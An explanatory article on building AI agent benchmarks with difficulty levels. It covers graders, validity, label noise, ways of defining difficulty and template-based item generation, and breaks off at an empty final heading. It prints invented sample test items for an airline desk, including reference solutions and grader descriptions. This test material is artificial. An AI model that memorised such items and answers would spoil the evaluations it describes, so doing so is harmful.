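# Generating test sets with difficulty levels for AI agents, and checking that the items are valid and hard as intended

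## What a levelled test set for agents contains and how it can mislead

An AI agent is a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, that uses tools in a loop. The model reads a request, calls a tool such as a flight search, reads the output and chooses the next call, until it stops and returns a result. The software that passes the messages and executes the calls is called a harness or scaffold. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, any test of an agent measures the model and harness together.

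An agent benchmark is a collection of tasks, called items, each with a fixed starting situation and a rule for telling success from failure. Developers run an agent on every item, often several times because its behaviour varies from run to run, and report the share it passes. In a levelled test set, the makers also sort the items from basic to complex. GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, has three levels, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) summarises as simple lookup, multi-step reasoning and the coordination of several tools. An item's intended difficulty is the level its makers assign before any agent has tried it. Its observed difficulty is how hard it proves when a range of agents attempt it, and this can differ from the intended difficulty.

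A test set for an airline's service desk might contain 120 items, 40 at each of three levels. Level 1 items require one lookup and one change to a booking. Level 2 items add a condition from the airline's rules, and level 3 items require several changes that depend on one another.

### One item, taken apart

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for items of this kind. A language model plays the customer, and the agent's tools use a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A level 2 item in the invented set is built the same way and has six parts.

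| Part | In this item | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Mara Lindt wants to move her Denver–Boston flight from 14 to 15 June, on the cheapest flight before noon, and will pay the difference with her gift card | Simulated customer |
| Database | Her economy reservation at $210; a gift card holding $120; three morning flights on 15 June, at $240 (no seats left), $260 and $380 | Agent, through the tools |
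| Tools | Look up a customer or reservation, search flights, change or cancel a reservation, issue a certificate | Agent |
| Policy | Economy tickets allow a change of date, basic economy tickets do not; the customer must confirm every change first | Agent |
| Reference solution | Move the reservation to the $260 flight and charge $50 to the gift card | Neither |
| Grader | A program that compares the final database with the one the reference solution produces | Neither |

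The full flight at $240 is a decoy, a record that resembles the right one but is wrong. An agent that sorts by price and overlooks the seat count will choose it.

The grader checks the final state of the database and ignores what the agent writes to the customer. Suppose one agent sends a warm message confirming the new flight but never calls the tool that changes the reservation, while another makes the change and writes only "Done." A grader that read the messages could easily pass the first agent and fail the second. The database shows whether the reservation has the new date and the gift card holds $70. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, call this final-state evaluation. An attempt succeeds if it ends in a state equivalent to the one that the reference tool calls produce, whatever route the agent took. The agent may search for flights before or after it opens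 the reservation, or search twice. Anthropic's engineers recommend the same for agents in general, because graders that require a fixed sequence of calls fail agents for valid approaches that nobody foresaw.

A grader that compares only part of the database can miss unwanted changes elsewhere. If it checked only Mara Lindt's reservation, it would pass an agent that handled that reservation correctly but also cancelled her other trip. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a set of 224 office tasks, compares the entire environment before and after each task, so it also detects when an agent does the job but deletes something unrelated.

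Even a complete comparison can wrongly pass or wrongly fail an agent. Yao and colleagues treat a matching database as necessary for success but not sufficient. An agent that moves the flight without asking for confirmation breaks the policy but still ends in the right state. τ-bench supports extra checks on actions and on what the agent communicates, but Keren and colleagues note that most items leave these out of the main score. The target state may also be too narrow. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked τ-bench's items by hand and found a booking for which the reference solution accepted only zero checked bags, although the policy also allowed three free ones. Anthropic describes a related case from the successor benchmark, where its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the reference solution did, and failed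 the item.

### Why makers generate items and want levels

Writing such items by hand is slow. According to Keren and colleagues, an author has to write the instruction for each item, configure the environment, derive the correct tool calls and verify that the target state is consistent and reachable. The first release of Terminal-Bench 3.0, a 2026 set of tasks that agents carry out largely at the command line, contains 74 items and took more than 100 contributors and reviewers to produce.

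A test set also becomes less useful as agents improve. A benchmark is saturated when the leading agents pass nearly everything they can pass, so that their scores bunch together. On the previous Terminal-Bench, two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, scored 83.8% and 78.9%, a gap of 4.9 points. On the harder new set they score 33.8% and 21.1%, a gap of 12.7 points. OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to many model providers, gives a best score of 80.0% on the airline items for November 2026. Its *τ²-Bench* page explains that the company uses these items to compare providers because they no longer reveal much about the models.

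Publishing a test set can also lead to contamination, in which a model is exposed to the items, their solutions or near copies of them before the test. This can happen by accident. In December 2025, the maintainers of a Princeton leaderboard withdrew a group of airline results because the worked examples they gave the agent included test items, according to Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new items, with settings that experimenters can vary, partly because an agent cannot look up the answers to newly generated items.

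A generator is a program or language model that produces test items. It can produce new items cheaply, and harder ones once agents can solve the existing ones, but it also produces faulty items just as quickly.

Breaking results down by level shows where an agent begins to fail, which the total score doesn't. This helps someone decide which requests to hand over to the agent. Suppose an agent passes 36 of the 40 airline-desk items at level 1, 27 at level 2 and 18 at level 3, for a total of 81 of 120, or 67.5%. A second agent that passes 27 at every level has the same total, but it fails about a third of the simplest requests, and its pass rate doesn't seem to depend on complexity.

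Including several difficulty levels also helps ensure that some items distinguish between agents. An item that every agent passes or every agent fails cannot help rank them. Since agents keep improving, a set with a wide range of difficulty should stay informative for longer than one whose items are all equally difficult.

### Task validity and outcome validity

All of this assumes that a pass means the agent can do the job. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) splits that assumption into two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve the item if and only if it has the ability the item is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent did the task. Inferring ability from a score requires both conditions, and either can fail while the other holds.

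τ-bench supplies a plain failure of task validity. Some of its airline customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct response is to refuse and leave the database untouched. An agent that returns an empty reply to everything also leaves the database untouched. Zhu and colleagues found that this do-nothing agent passes 38% of the airline items, which is 19 of 50, ahead of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o at 35%. The grader is right about the final state in these cases. The trouble is that an agent can reach that state without knowing any airline rules.

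SWE-bench Verified illustrates a failure of outcome validity. Agents repair real bugs in open-source software, and the grader runs tests on the repaired code. If the tests skip an important case, a wrong repair can pass, as several audits of the benchmark have shown.

Many such failures come from errors in the test set, known as label noise. These include wrong reference solutions, faulty graders and wrong level labels. In one airline item, the reference solution sends a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy permits a certificate only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wants to do neither, so an agent that follows the policy fails. Cuadron and colleagues also judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions underspecified. A typical one tells the customer to pay with "the credit card" when two are on file and the grader accepts only one.

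They repaired the items and ran three models again, without any of the safeguards that their paper proposes.

| Model | Original airline items | Repaired airline items |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first. The original gaps between models were small for a test with 50 items and three runs, so the first ranking was not very reliable. The repairs also gave the simulated customers fuller instructions, which may have made some items easier as well as fairer. Still, one model's score rose by 33.6 points and another's by 9.2, which suggests that errors in a test set can lower some models' scores much more than others'.

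An agent can still pass a faulty item, for example by happening to charge the card that the grader accepts. Drawing on the same audit, Rabanser and colleagues set aside 24 of the 50 airline items and kept 26. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for those 26 lists a best score of 83.1%, or 21.6 passes on average, and its page for all 50 lists a best score of 58.8%, or 29.4 passes. If the two pages list the same thirteen agents, the top scorer on the full set passed at least seven or eight of the faulty items on average. Repairs have continued since then, and the software company Future AGI reports more than 75 fixes to items in the 2026 release of the benchmark.

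### What a falling success rate can mean

The agent that passes 36, 27 and 18 items at the three levels has pass rates of 90%, 67.5% and 45%. The natural interpretation, which may be correct, is that it handles simple requests but struggles as they become more complex. It may lack the ability that the levels are supposed to test, which here is carrying out linked changes under several rules at once.

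But the items may be broken. Suppose 10 items at level 2 and 20 at level 3 have wrong reference solutions, and the agent fails all of them.

| Level | Items | Passed | Success rate | Broken | Success rate on sound items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 36 | 90% | 0 | 36 of 40, or 90% |
| 2 | 40 | 27 | 67.5% | 10 | 27 of 30, or 90% |
| 3 | 40 | 18 | 45% | 20 | 18 of 20, or 90% |

The agent is equally good at all three levels, and the whole decline comes from the makers' mistakes. Having half the items in a level broken is close to the rate in the real airline set, where 24 of 50 were broken. We should also expect more errors at the hardest level, because longer solutions have more steps that can be wrong. If each step of a reference solution has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a two-step solution contains an error about 10% of the time and a twelve-step solution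 about 46% of the time.

A sound item may also be hard in a way that nobody intended. Suppose 20 of the level 3 items require the agent to add up fares for a family of five without a calculator tool, and it gets all 20 sums wrong. Every item has a correct answer and a fair grader. The failures reveal a real weakness in arithmetic, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that the agent cannot apply several rules at once. Such a problem is plausible in service-desk work. When Rabanser and colleagues had a language model check τ-bench transcripts for breaches of the rules, wrong charges and refunds were the most frequent kind.

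The success rates are the same in all these cases, and running the agent more often only measures them more precisely. Anthropic's engineers offer the rule of thumb that an item is most often broken if a frontier model fails it in every one of many attempts. Such a result is a good reason to inspect an item, but it is weaker evidence of a fault at the top level of a set, where the makers were trying to write items that agents fail. Several explanations can also apply at once. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results, Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. The grader had rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", some instructions were ambiguous, and some results were impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. Because the harness and the items both changed, the two scores don't show how much each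 change contributed.

Someone has to look beyond the scores to tell whether the agent or the item caused a failure. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed attempts by hand and attributed 36 to the agent and 4 to the item. Reading by hand is practical for 40 attempts, but much less so for the thousands of items a generator can produce in a day.

The order of work matters. Makers first decide what each level should vary, because they need that decision to tell intended difficulty from unintended difficulty. They generate the items with a program or a language model, and check that each one has a solution and a fair grader. Then they audit the finished set for remaining errors, leaks, and any advantage to the model that wrote the items. They should run a range of agents only after this audit, to test whether the higher levels are harder and for the intended reason, because a broken item left in at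 that stage looks exactly like a hard one. The makers can then use the results to work out how many items each level needs and which ones to replace as agents improve.

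## Deciding what each difficulty level should mean

Test makers can define a level by the features of its items, by the time a skilled person needs for them, or by the share of them that a specified agent passes. These definitions can place the same item at different levels. For example, most agents may fall for a trap in a request that takes an airline clerk two minutes, but easily handle a tedious request that takes the clerk half an hour.

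### Features of the item

A definition by features specifies, for each level, how many steps depend on one another, how many tool calls change data, what the customer leaves out, which decoys the database contains, and whether any rules conflict. Makers can check most of these features, often with a program, before any agent tries the items. If agents then fail more often at a higher level, the makers already have a possible explanation.

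Keren and colleagues divide these features into two kinds. Structural difficulty depends on the length of the reference sequence of tool calls and on how many of those calls change data instead of only reading it. Interaction difficulty comes from the conditions under which the agent must find that sequence, such as an ambiguous instruction, misleading or out-of-date records, or an uncooperative customer. The full flight at $240 in Mara Lindt's item adds interaction difficulty, since the reference solution would be the same without it.

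The items they generated for an airline, a shop and a telephone company give evidence on both. Agents scored 13 to 20 percentage points lower on items with long reference sequences than on items with short ones. In the airline and shop sets, they scored 16 to 31 points lower on items where a large share of the calls changed data. These comparisons are rough because the items compared may differ in other ways too. The test of interaction difficulty was cleaner because it kept each item's tool sequence the same. Keren and colleagues had a language model add decoys, vaguer instructions and demands that the policy forbids to finished items. When the stronger of two rewriting models did this, the success rates of two agents fell by 36% to 55%.

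The main weakness of this approach is that a feature doesn't necessarily make an item harder for every agent. Qwen-32B, for example, passed 28% of the telephone company's original items and 31% of the supposedly harder ones. A list of features also doesn't show how much each one adds to the difficulty, so it can't settle whether five steps without a decoy are harder than two steps with three decoys.

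### What the older theories of complexity would count

Researchers who study human work and learning faced this problem decades ago. *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (Doleh, Somers and Chinnam, 2026) combines four of their theories (Wood's, Campbell's, Liu and Li's, and Sweller's) into one score for written decision scenarios.

| Theory | What it counts | At the airline desk |
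|---|---|---|
| Wood (1986) | Separate acts, the information each act needs, how closely the acts must fit together, and whether the situation changes on the way | Tool calls, the facts each call needs, changes that must come in a fixed order |
| Campbell (1988) | Several possible routes, several desired outcomes, conflicts between them, and uncertainty | A customer who wants both the cheapest flight and the earliest |
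| Liu and Li (2012) | Ten properties, among them size, variety, ambiguity, unreliable information, novelty and time pressure | "The credit card" when two are on file, or a misremembered date |
| Sweller (1994) | How many pieces of information a person must consider at the same time because each affects the others | A fare, a gift-card balance and a baggage fee that together decide which flight is possible |

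The theories disagree about how difficult a request for ten unrelated seat changes is. Wood's count goes up with every change, while Sweller's stays low because no change affects another. Doleh and colleagues had to settle such conflicts with weights. In their version of Wood's theory, each separate act adds half a point, up to ten acts, and turning loosely connected acts into a tightly linked network adds four points. They chose the weights during a pilot so that scores would be well spread across three levels.

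When Doleh and colleagues tried other weightings, the order of the scenarios hardly changed. But Liu and Li's properties account for 48% of the variation in the total and Sweller's for 2%, so sorting items by the total would nearly ignore the one theory that is wholly about interdependence. All four theories also describe demands on people, and whether such scores track what is hard for agents needs separate testing. For someone building a test set, the theories are probably more useful as a checklist of things to vary or keep constant than as a formula.

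### The time a skilled person needs

Human time avoids the weighting problem, because a clock adds everything up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses it as the scale for a large set of mostly software tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people attempt most of the tasks under the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that it succeeds half the time. The formula, which METR (2026) sets out in an analysis of its modelling assumptions, is equivalent to

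p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, h the agent's horizon, and β a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 60 minutes and β = 1, an agent has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task, 50% on a 60-minute task and 20% on a four-hour task.

Readers can understand a scale in minutes without having seen the test, and an item that takes a clerk ten minutes will still take ten minutes after the next model comes out. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up. In a long task, as METR defines it, the later parts depend on the earlier ones. The same applies to an airline request with several changes.

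Task times are hard to measure accurately. METR estimates that 80% of single timings fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of 4. A six-minute item could easily be timed at two minutes or eighteen, which might put it in the wrong level. Averaging the times of four people narrows the factor to about 1.7. For the 120 airline-desk items, that means 480 timed attempts, or 80 hours of work at ten minutes each, so it is practical for short items.

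The result also depends on whom the makers time and how they treat failed attempts. A clerk who has worked at the desk for years would be faster than a new one, and METR's testers are closer to the new clerk because they know little about the project a task comes from. METR also leaves failed attempts out of its averages. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included them and found that the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

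A more serious objection for a service desk is that human time may barely distinguish easy from hard among short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks with results from 26 models, and estimated each task's difficulty for AI separately from its human time. Longer tasks were clearly harder over the whole range, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Most airline requests would probably fall inside that range, and if they behave like software tasks, levels set at 3, 10 and 25 minutes would be about equally difficult for an agent.

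Tasks of the same length can also differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it solved about a third on every attempt and another third on none, according to METR. The differences between kinds of work are even larger. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. A ten-minute item that the agent handles through tool calls therefore does not belong in the same level as one that requires clicking through a booking website for ten minutes.

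Few of the longest tasks have measured human times. In the January version of its suite, METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. The November update added longer tasks. METR's report on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), notes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update also includes work that calls for judgment, for which human time is an even weaker guide to difficulty. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

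### A target success rate for a named agent

The third definition is based on how often a chosen model passes. *Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of items as trivial if OpenAI's o4-mini passes 90% of it, easy at 75%, medium at 50% and hard at 25%. The settings of an item generator are adjusted until the pass rate is close to the target. This gives benchmark makers the spread of difficulty they want without a theory of what makes an item hard, and it avoids levels that every model passes or every model fails.

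A difficulty label defined by pass rate also doesn't explain why the agent fails. A maker who searches for items with a 25% pass rate may be collecting items whose reference solutions are wrong. The agents' results also can't refute such a label, as they can a label based on the items' features. If "complex" means "o4-mini passes a quarter of these", then o4-mini's failures are no evidence that the items are complex in any other sense.

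The pass rate depends on the whole test setup as well as on the agent. On 50 new airline items from Keren and colleagues, GPT-5.2 passed 49% when Gemini 3 Flash played the customer and 34% when GPT-5.2 played the customer. Gemini 3 Flash as the agent passed 34% with Gemini 3 Flash as the customer and 56% with GPT-5.2. Changing the simulated customer would therefore move the items from medium difficulty to fairly hard for GPT-5.2, and would reverse which agent scores higher.

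Difficulty labels can also go out of date. "Hard for o4-mini" stays true for as long as anyone can run o4-mini, but it stops being informative once people have moved on to other models. A label that means "hard for current agents" soon becomes false. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. By METR's formula with β = 1, that increase raises the chance of success on a five-hour task from 50% to 71%. The interval around the second horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the size of the jump is uncertain.

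The trend in horizons is more certain than any single jump. Suppose horizons double every four months, the pace Newsroom America gives for METR's original plot. With β = 1, every doubling of the horizon doubles the odds of success. The best agent's success rate on a level set at 25% today would then rise as follows.

| Months after release | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 4 | 40% |
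| 8 | 57% |
| 12 | 73% |
| 16 | 84% |

Within a year the level would move from "hard" to roughly what Dsouza and colleagues call "easy", with no change to its items. At METR's long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months, the move would take 18 to 21 months. It would also take longer if success depended less steeply on task length, and agents may not improve as quickly at service-desk work as at software. Still, anyone who defines levels this way has to record the agent, the simulated customer and the date, and should expect to redo the work.

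### The specification for the airline desk

Item features are the best basis for difficulty levels in the airline-desk set. Its items are short, so the time a person takes to complete them would probably sort them badly, and its users want to know what an agent cannot yet do. Because success rates don't define the levels, they can be used to check the labels.

The rough levels given earlier for this set need to be more precise. Level 2 added a rule and level 3 added linked changes, but it was unclear whether level 3 kept the rule. Mara Lindt's level 2 item also contained a decoy that wasn't in the level's description, so an agent that failed it might have misread the policy or just overlooked the seat count. The stricter levels are basic, intermediate and complex. Each still has 40 items, and each includes the requirements of the level below it. One family of three items shows how the levels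 build on each other.

In the basic item, Mara Lindt asks the desk to cancel her Denver–Chicago trip on 3 July and refund the $100 fare to her gift card. She supplies every fact the agent needs, including the passenger's name, and the policy allows the refund. The refund raises the card's balance from $120 to $220.

The intermediate item begins with the same cancellation. She then asks to move her $210 Denver–Boston flight to the $380 departure on 15 June, and after that to move her return to the latest flight on 19 June that the card's remaining balance covers. The outbound change costs $170, which is more than the card held before the refund, and leaves $50. The return flights cost an extra $30, $45 or $90, and later departures cost more. The correct choice is the $45 flight, which leaves $5 on the card. An agent that changes the return first has a balance of $220, so it picks the $90 flight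 and can no longer pay for the outbound change.

In the complex item she makes the same request word for word, but the database contains two more records. One is a decoy booking, a second $100 trip from Denver to Chicago on 3 July, under the same account but for Jonas Lindt. The other is a return flight that costs $48 extra and leaves after the $45 one. It looks like the right choice, but a partner airline operates it, and the policy forbids moving economy tickets to partner flights. At every level, the simulated customer is told to accept the next latest flight if the agent refuses one. The agent also has the same policy document at every level, so it doesn't have to read more rules for the complex items.

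| Step up | Added | Held fixed | Result that would refute the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic to intermediate | Two more changes, each dependent on the balance that the previous one leaves, and the searches they need | Tools, policy, cooperative customer, complete instructions, no decoys | Agents pass as often as they pass three unrelated changes |
| Intermediate to complex | A decoy booking and a flight that the policy forbids | The request, the three changes, their order and the reference solution | Agents pass as often as at the intermediate level, or fail mostly for reasons unconnected with the decoy or the rule |

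The first test requires more than a drop in scores. An agent that gets a single change right 90% of the time would get three unrelated changes right about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), or on 29 of 40 items. If it passes 36 basic items and 27 intermediate ones, its intermediate score is only two items below that figure, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The makers can check directly whether the order of the changes adds difficulty by running a control version in which a separate card pays for each change, so that the order no longer matters.

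The step to the complex level adds two features at once, which would normally make it unclear which one caused a failure. Here the final database shows the cause: Jonas Lindt's trip is gone if the agent cancelled the wrong one, and Mara Lindt has a seat on the partner's flight if the agent booked the forbidden flight. Both Chicago trips cost $100 so that an agent that cancels the wrong one still reaches the last change with $50 on the card and is tested on the forbidden flight.

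## Generating items from a program with adjustable settings

Mara Lindt's three items follow a pattern that a program can reuse with other customers, routes and prices. A template is such a pattern written as code. It has settings, such as the number of decoys, and it builds an item that matches the settings and works out the correct answer.

### How the code arrives at the answer

The intermediate item works only if its prices fit together. Let b be the balance on the gift card, r the refund for the cancelled trip and o the cost of the outbound change. Let c be the cost of the correct return flight and w the cost of the next one after it. The prices must satisfy

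b < o ≤ b + r

c ≤ b + r − o < w ≤ b + r

The first line makes the outbound change depend on the refund, and the second makes the choice of return flight depend on the money left after the refund and the outbound change. Mara Lindt's figures satisfy both lines, since 120 < 170 ≤ 220 and 45 ≤ 50 < 90 ≤ 220. The program draws prices at random, discards any combination that breaks a condition, and copies the rest into the instruction, the database and the reference solution. For a complex item, it also adds a decoy trip with the same fare r and a partner flight that leaves after the correct one and costs between c and b + r − o.

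The program adds up fares and copies prices between files, so most of the mistakes people make in reference solutions can't occur. The remaining errors are in the code. If the programmer misread the refund rule, every item from the template has a wrong answer, but one correction fixes them all.

The instruction and the reference solution can also fail to match if different parts of the program produce them. In a sample airline item from Dsouza and colleagues, the customer asks for flights from New York to Detroit on 25 May, but the reference solution searches for flights from Phoenix to Dallas on 18 May. According to a note under the item, the agent should follow the customer's wording. This error wouldn't affect the grade because a search doesn't change the database, but if a booking had the same mismatch, every agent that did as the customer asked would fail.

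That item also shows how artificial generated requests can be. After the search, the customer books a trip from Seattle to Newark and then requests a $170 certificate without giving a reason. The program drew these actions at random, so nothing connects them. A more careful template would avoid this, but it could still produce only the situations its writer had thought of. The tools are limited too. According to *SynthTools* (2025), tools that run as ordinary code behave the same way every time but are simpler than the tools a language model can imitate.

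Variety is limited too. Forty items from one template have different names and prices but require the same plan, so an agent that finds the right order of changes once will probably find it in all forty. Each level therefore needs several templates. New random draws give items that no model has seen, but anyone with the generator can also train an agent on its output, as *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) does with its own generator.

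### Separate settings for length and decoys

The simplest way to produce difficulty levels is to change one number. *AgentLTL* (2026) has five levels, and each template has a single setting, such as the length of a list to work through, that makes the task longer without changing the procedure. *Agentick* (2026) changes several settings together at each of its four levels, which makes it harder to tell which one causes a failure.

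AgentCE-Bench, from *ACE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), has two settings that test makers can change separately. Each item is a grid of 35 cells, such as a timetable with five days and seven periods, and the agent has to fill the empty cells, called hidden slots. The first setting, H, is the number of hidden slots, which determines the length of the task. Each hidden slot has 25 candidates. Some break a rule for that slot, such as a maximum price for one course, and the agent can rule them out by looking at the slot alone. Others, called decoys, obey the slot's rules but make the whole grid break a global rule, such as a cap on the total price. The second setting, the decoy budget B, is the number of decoys in the item. It ranges from 0 to 10 in the design and went up to 25 in the experiments.

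The program first fills the whole grid with the answer, derives global rules that this grid obeys, and then empties H cells. It adds decoys one slot at a time. To test a possible decoy, it puts the correct items in all later slots and tries every combination of correct items and decoys in the earlier slots. It accepts the decoy only if the grid breaks a global rule in every combination.

This test guarantees that each item has exactly one solution. In any completed grid that contains a decoy, all the slots after the last decoy hold their correct items. The program has already checked this case and found that it breaks a rule, so the grid is not a solution.

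In one example, 15 decoys are split 7, 5, 2 and 1 among four of five hidden slots. This gives 8 × 6 × 3 × 2 = 288 ways to fill the grid that obey each slot's own rules, but only one also obeys the global rules. Without decoys, there would be only one way to obey the slots' own rules, and the agent could solve each slot separately. The program also prioritizes decoys that break no rule while later slots are still empty, so that the mistake shows up late.

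Yang and colleagues ran 13 models on 324 items in six subject areas, from timetables to meal plans. They give the results by setting as charts, which show these trends:

| Hidden slots | Decoy budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 21 | 0 | The number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the hidden slots, for three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model |
| 15 | 0 to 25 | The scores of the same three models fall as decoys are added |
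| 1 to 21 | 0 to 25 | Stronger models score lower as either setting rises; the weakest score near zero almost everywhere |

Averaged over all settings, scores ranged from 0.6% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 84.9% for the largest. The general decline is more reliable than a model's score at any one combination of settings, because each combination has only six items, one per subject area. One extra success raises that score by 17 points.

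Test makers can change the two settings separately, but both affect how hard an item is, since every extra slot gives the agent another chance to make a mistake. The settings also limit each other at the extremes. For example, a single hidden slot with 25 candidates has room for only 24 decoys, so a budget of 25 decoys isn't possible.

AgentCE-Bench's environment takes little time to run because its tools only look things up in stored files. In τ²-bench, the simulated customer and the rest of the environment take up 41% of the running time, according to Yang and colleagues. The drawback of AgentCE-Bench's approach is that an agent never has to ask a customer anything or deal with a vague answer.

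### Tuning the settings to a target success rate

Test makers can choose the settings by judgment or search for values at which a given agent passes a chosen share of the items. Dsouza and colleagues use a language model for this search in their method, BeTaL (Benchmark Tuning with an LLM-in-the-loop).

1. A designer model reads a description of the test, the range allowed for each setting and the target success rate. It proposes a value for every setting.
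2. The program builds a small batch of items with those values. For the airline items, a batch is 30.
3. A target agent attempts the batch.
4. The software calculates the gap, |observed success − target success|.
5. The designer model receives a summary of the settings and results so far, and proposes new values.

After ten rounds, the software keeps the settings with the smallest gap and tests them by building a larger set of items (50 in the airline case).

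In an invented example for the airline desk, the makers want complex items that a certain agent passes half the time. They keep the three linked changes fixed and let the designer model choose one to three decoy bookings, one to three forbidden flights, and 6 to 60 flights per search. It proposes the lowest value of each. The program builds 30 items and the agent passes 21, or 70%, so the gap is |0.70 − 0.50| = 0.20. Given this result, the designer model raises decoy bookings and forbidden flights to two each for the next round. Because this tuning targets one agent's pass rate, only other agents' results can test whether the items are correctly labeled complex.

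Dsouza and colleagues tried BeTaL with their four target rates (0.90, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25) on three kinds of items. These were new τ-bench airline items, arithmetic puzzles in which the agent must find the operations that turn one number into another, and puzzles about moving pieces on a board. With GPT-5 as the designer model, the average gap in the final sets was 5.3 percentage points for the board puzzles, 9.0 for arithmetic and 13.2 for the airline. The airline results depended on the designer model:

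| Designer model | Average gap in the best of ten rounds | Average gap in the final set | Average gap when prompted without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5.0 points | 7.7 points | 11.9 points |
| Grok 4 | 3.9 points | 10.3 points | 31.9 points |
| GPT-5 | 5.3 points | 13.2 points | 23.6 points |

Random settings missed the airline targets by 37.3 points on average, and the designer models did better even without feedback. On the board puzzles, all three models did worse than random settings, missing by 26.1 to 45.3 points compared with 25.4. A language model's opinion of what another model will find hard is therefore a poor basis for assigning levels unless someone checks it against real attempts.

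The benefit of the full search is less certain. When Opus 4.1 made several proposals at once and the software kept the one that did best in a short trial, the airline gap was 10.0 points, compared with 7.7 for BeTaL. Each experiment was repeated only three times, and the margins of error are larger than this difference.

Chance accounts for part of these gaps. Even with perfectly chosen settings, a set of 50 items would miss the four targets by about 5 points on average. Chance also makes the search look more accurate than it is. Suppose the target is 50% and all ten rounds use settings with a true success rate of 60%. With 30 items per round, there is a 56% chance that at least one round shows exactly 50%, and BeTaL would select it. This probably explains part of why the gap grew from 4 or 5 points during the search to between 8 and 13 in the final sets. Testing a second batch of items from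 the chosen settings before accepting them would reveal many such lucky rounds.

Designer models can mistake chance for a pattern too. In one airline search, the target was a 75% failure rate. Four actions with two passengers and two bags had given 70%, and so had five actions with two passengers and three bags. Opus 4.1 then proposed four actions with two passengers and three bags, reasoning that this intermediate setting might give a slightly higher rate than either. The 5-point gap to the target is equivalent to one or two items in a batch of 30.

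*AutoDataBench* (2026) reports that agents that write tasks for other models do even worse. Some estimated a task's pass rate from one sample, made a single large change and delivered the task without retesting it. Others added a condition to make a task harder but then spelled it out in the instruction, which removed the difficulty.

Some target success rates can't be reached, whatever settings the designer model proposes. For the airline items, the gaps were largest at the 90% target, which suggests that o4-mini couldn't pass 90% of even the simplest items the template allowed. Spivey and Huang (2026), in *BeTaL-GBI*, used simulated agents to demonstrate the problem. The weakest agent could only reach success rates between 2% and 73%, so no settings could have produced an easy set for it. They also point out that the gap is meaningless if the agent's answers never reach the grader. In an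 earlier experiment of theirs, a small Qwen model answered in the wrong format on all 768 attempts, and easier items wouldn't have changed that. Their remedy is to calculate the success rate only among correctly formatted answers, and to stop the search if fewer than 5% of answers are correctly formatted.

Dsouza and colleagues also asked Opus 4.1 to invent the settings. It added some that the human version lacked, such as how cooperative the customer is and whether the customer states preferences openly. People then programmed the feasible ones. With the invented settings, the medium and hard sets came as close as 1 or 2 points to their targets. The invented settings gave less control over the easier sets, where the gap reached 24.4 points with GPT-5 as the designer model and 23.3 with Opus 4.1, compared with 15.6 and 13.3 for the settings that people had written.

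All of these searches used o4-mini as the target agent. Dsouza and colleagues then gave the finished sets to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models had success rates similar to o4-mini's on the airline items. Their success rates on the puzzles were further from the targets, but they still scored lower on the sets meant to be harder. Dsouza and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the items test fundamental abilities. That seems too strong to me, because the three models are about the same age and may well share weaknesses unrelated to the intended ability.

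### When the search changes the wrong setting

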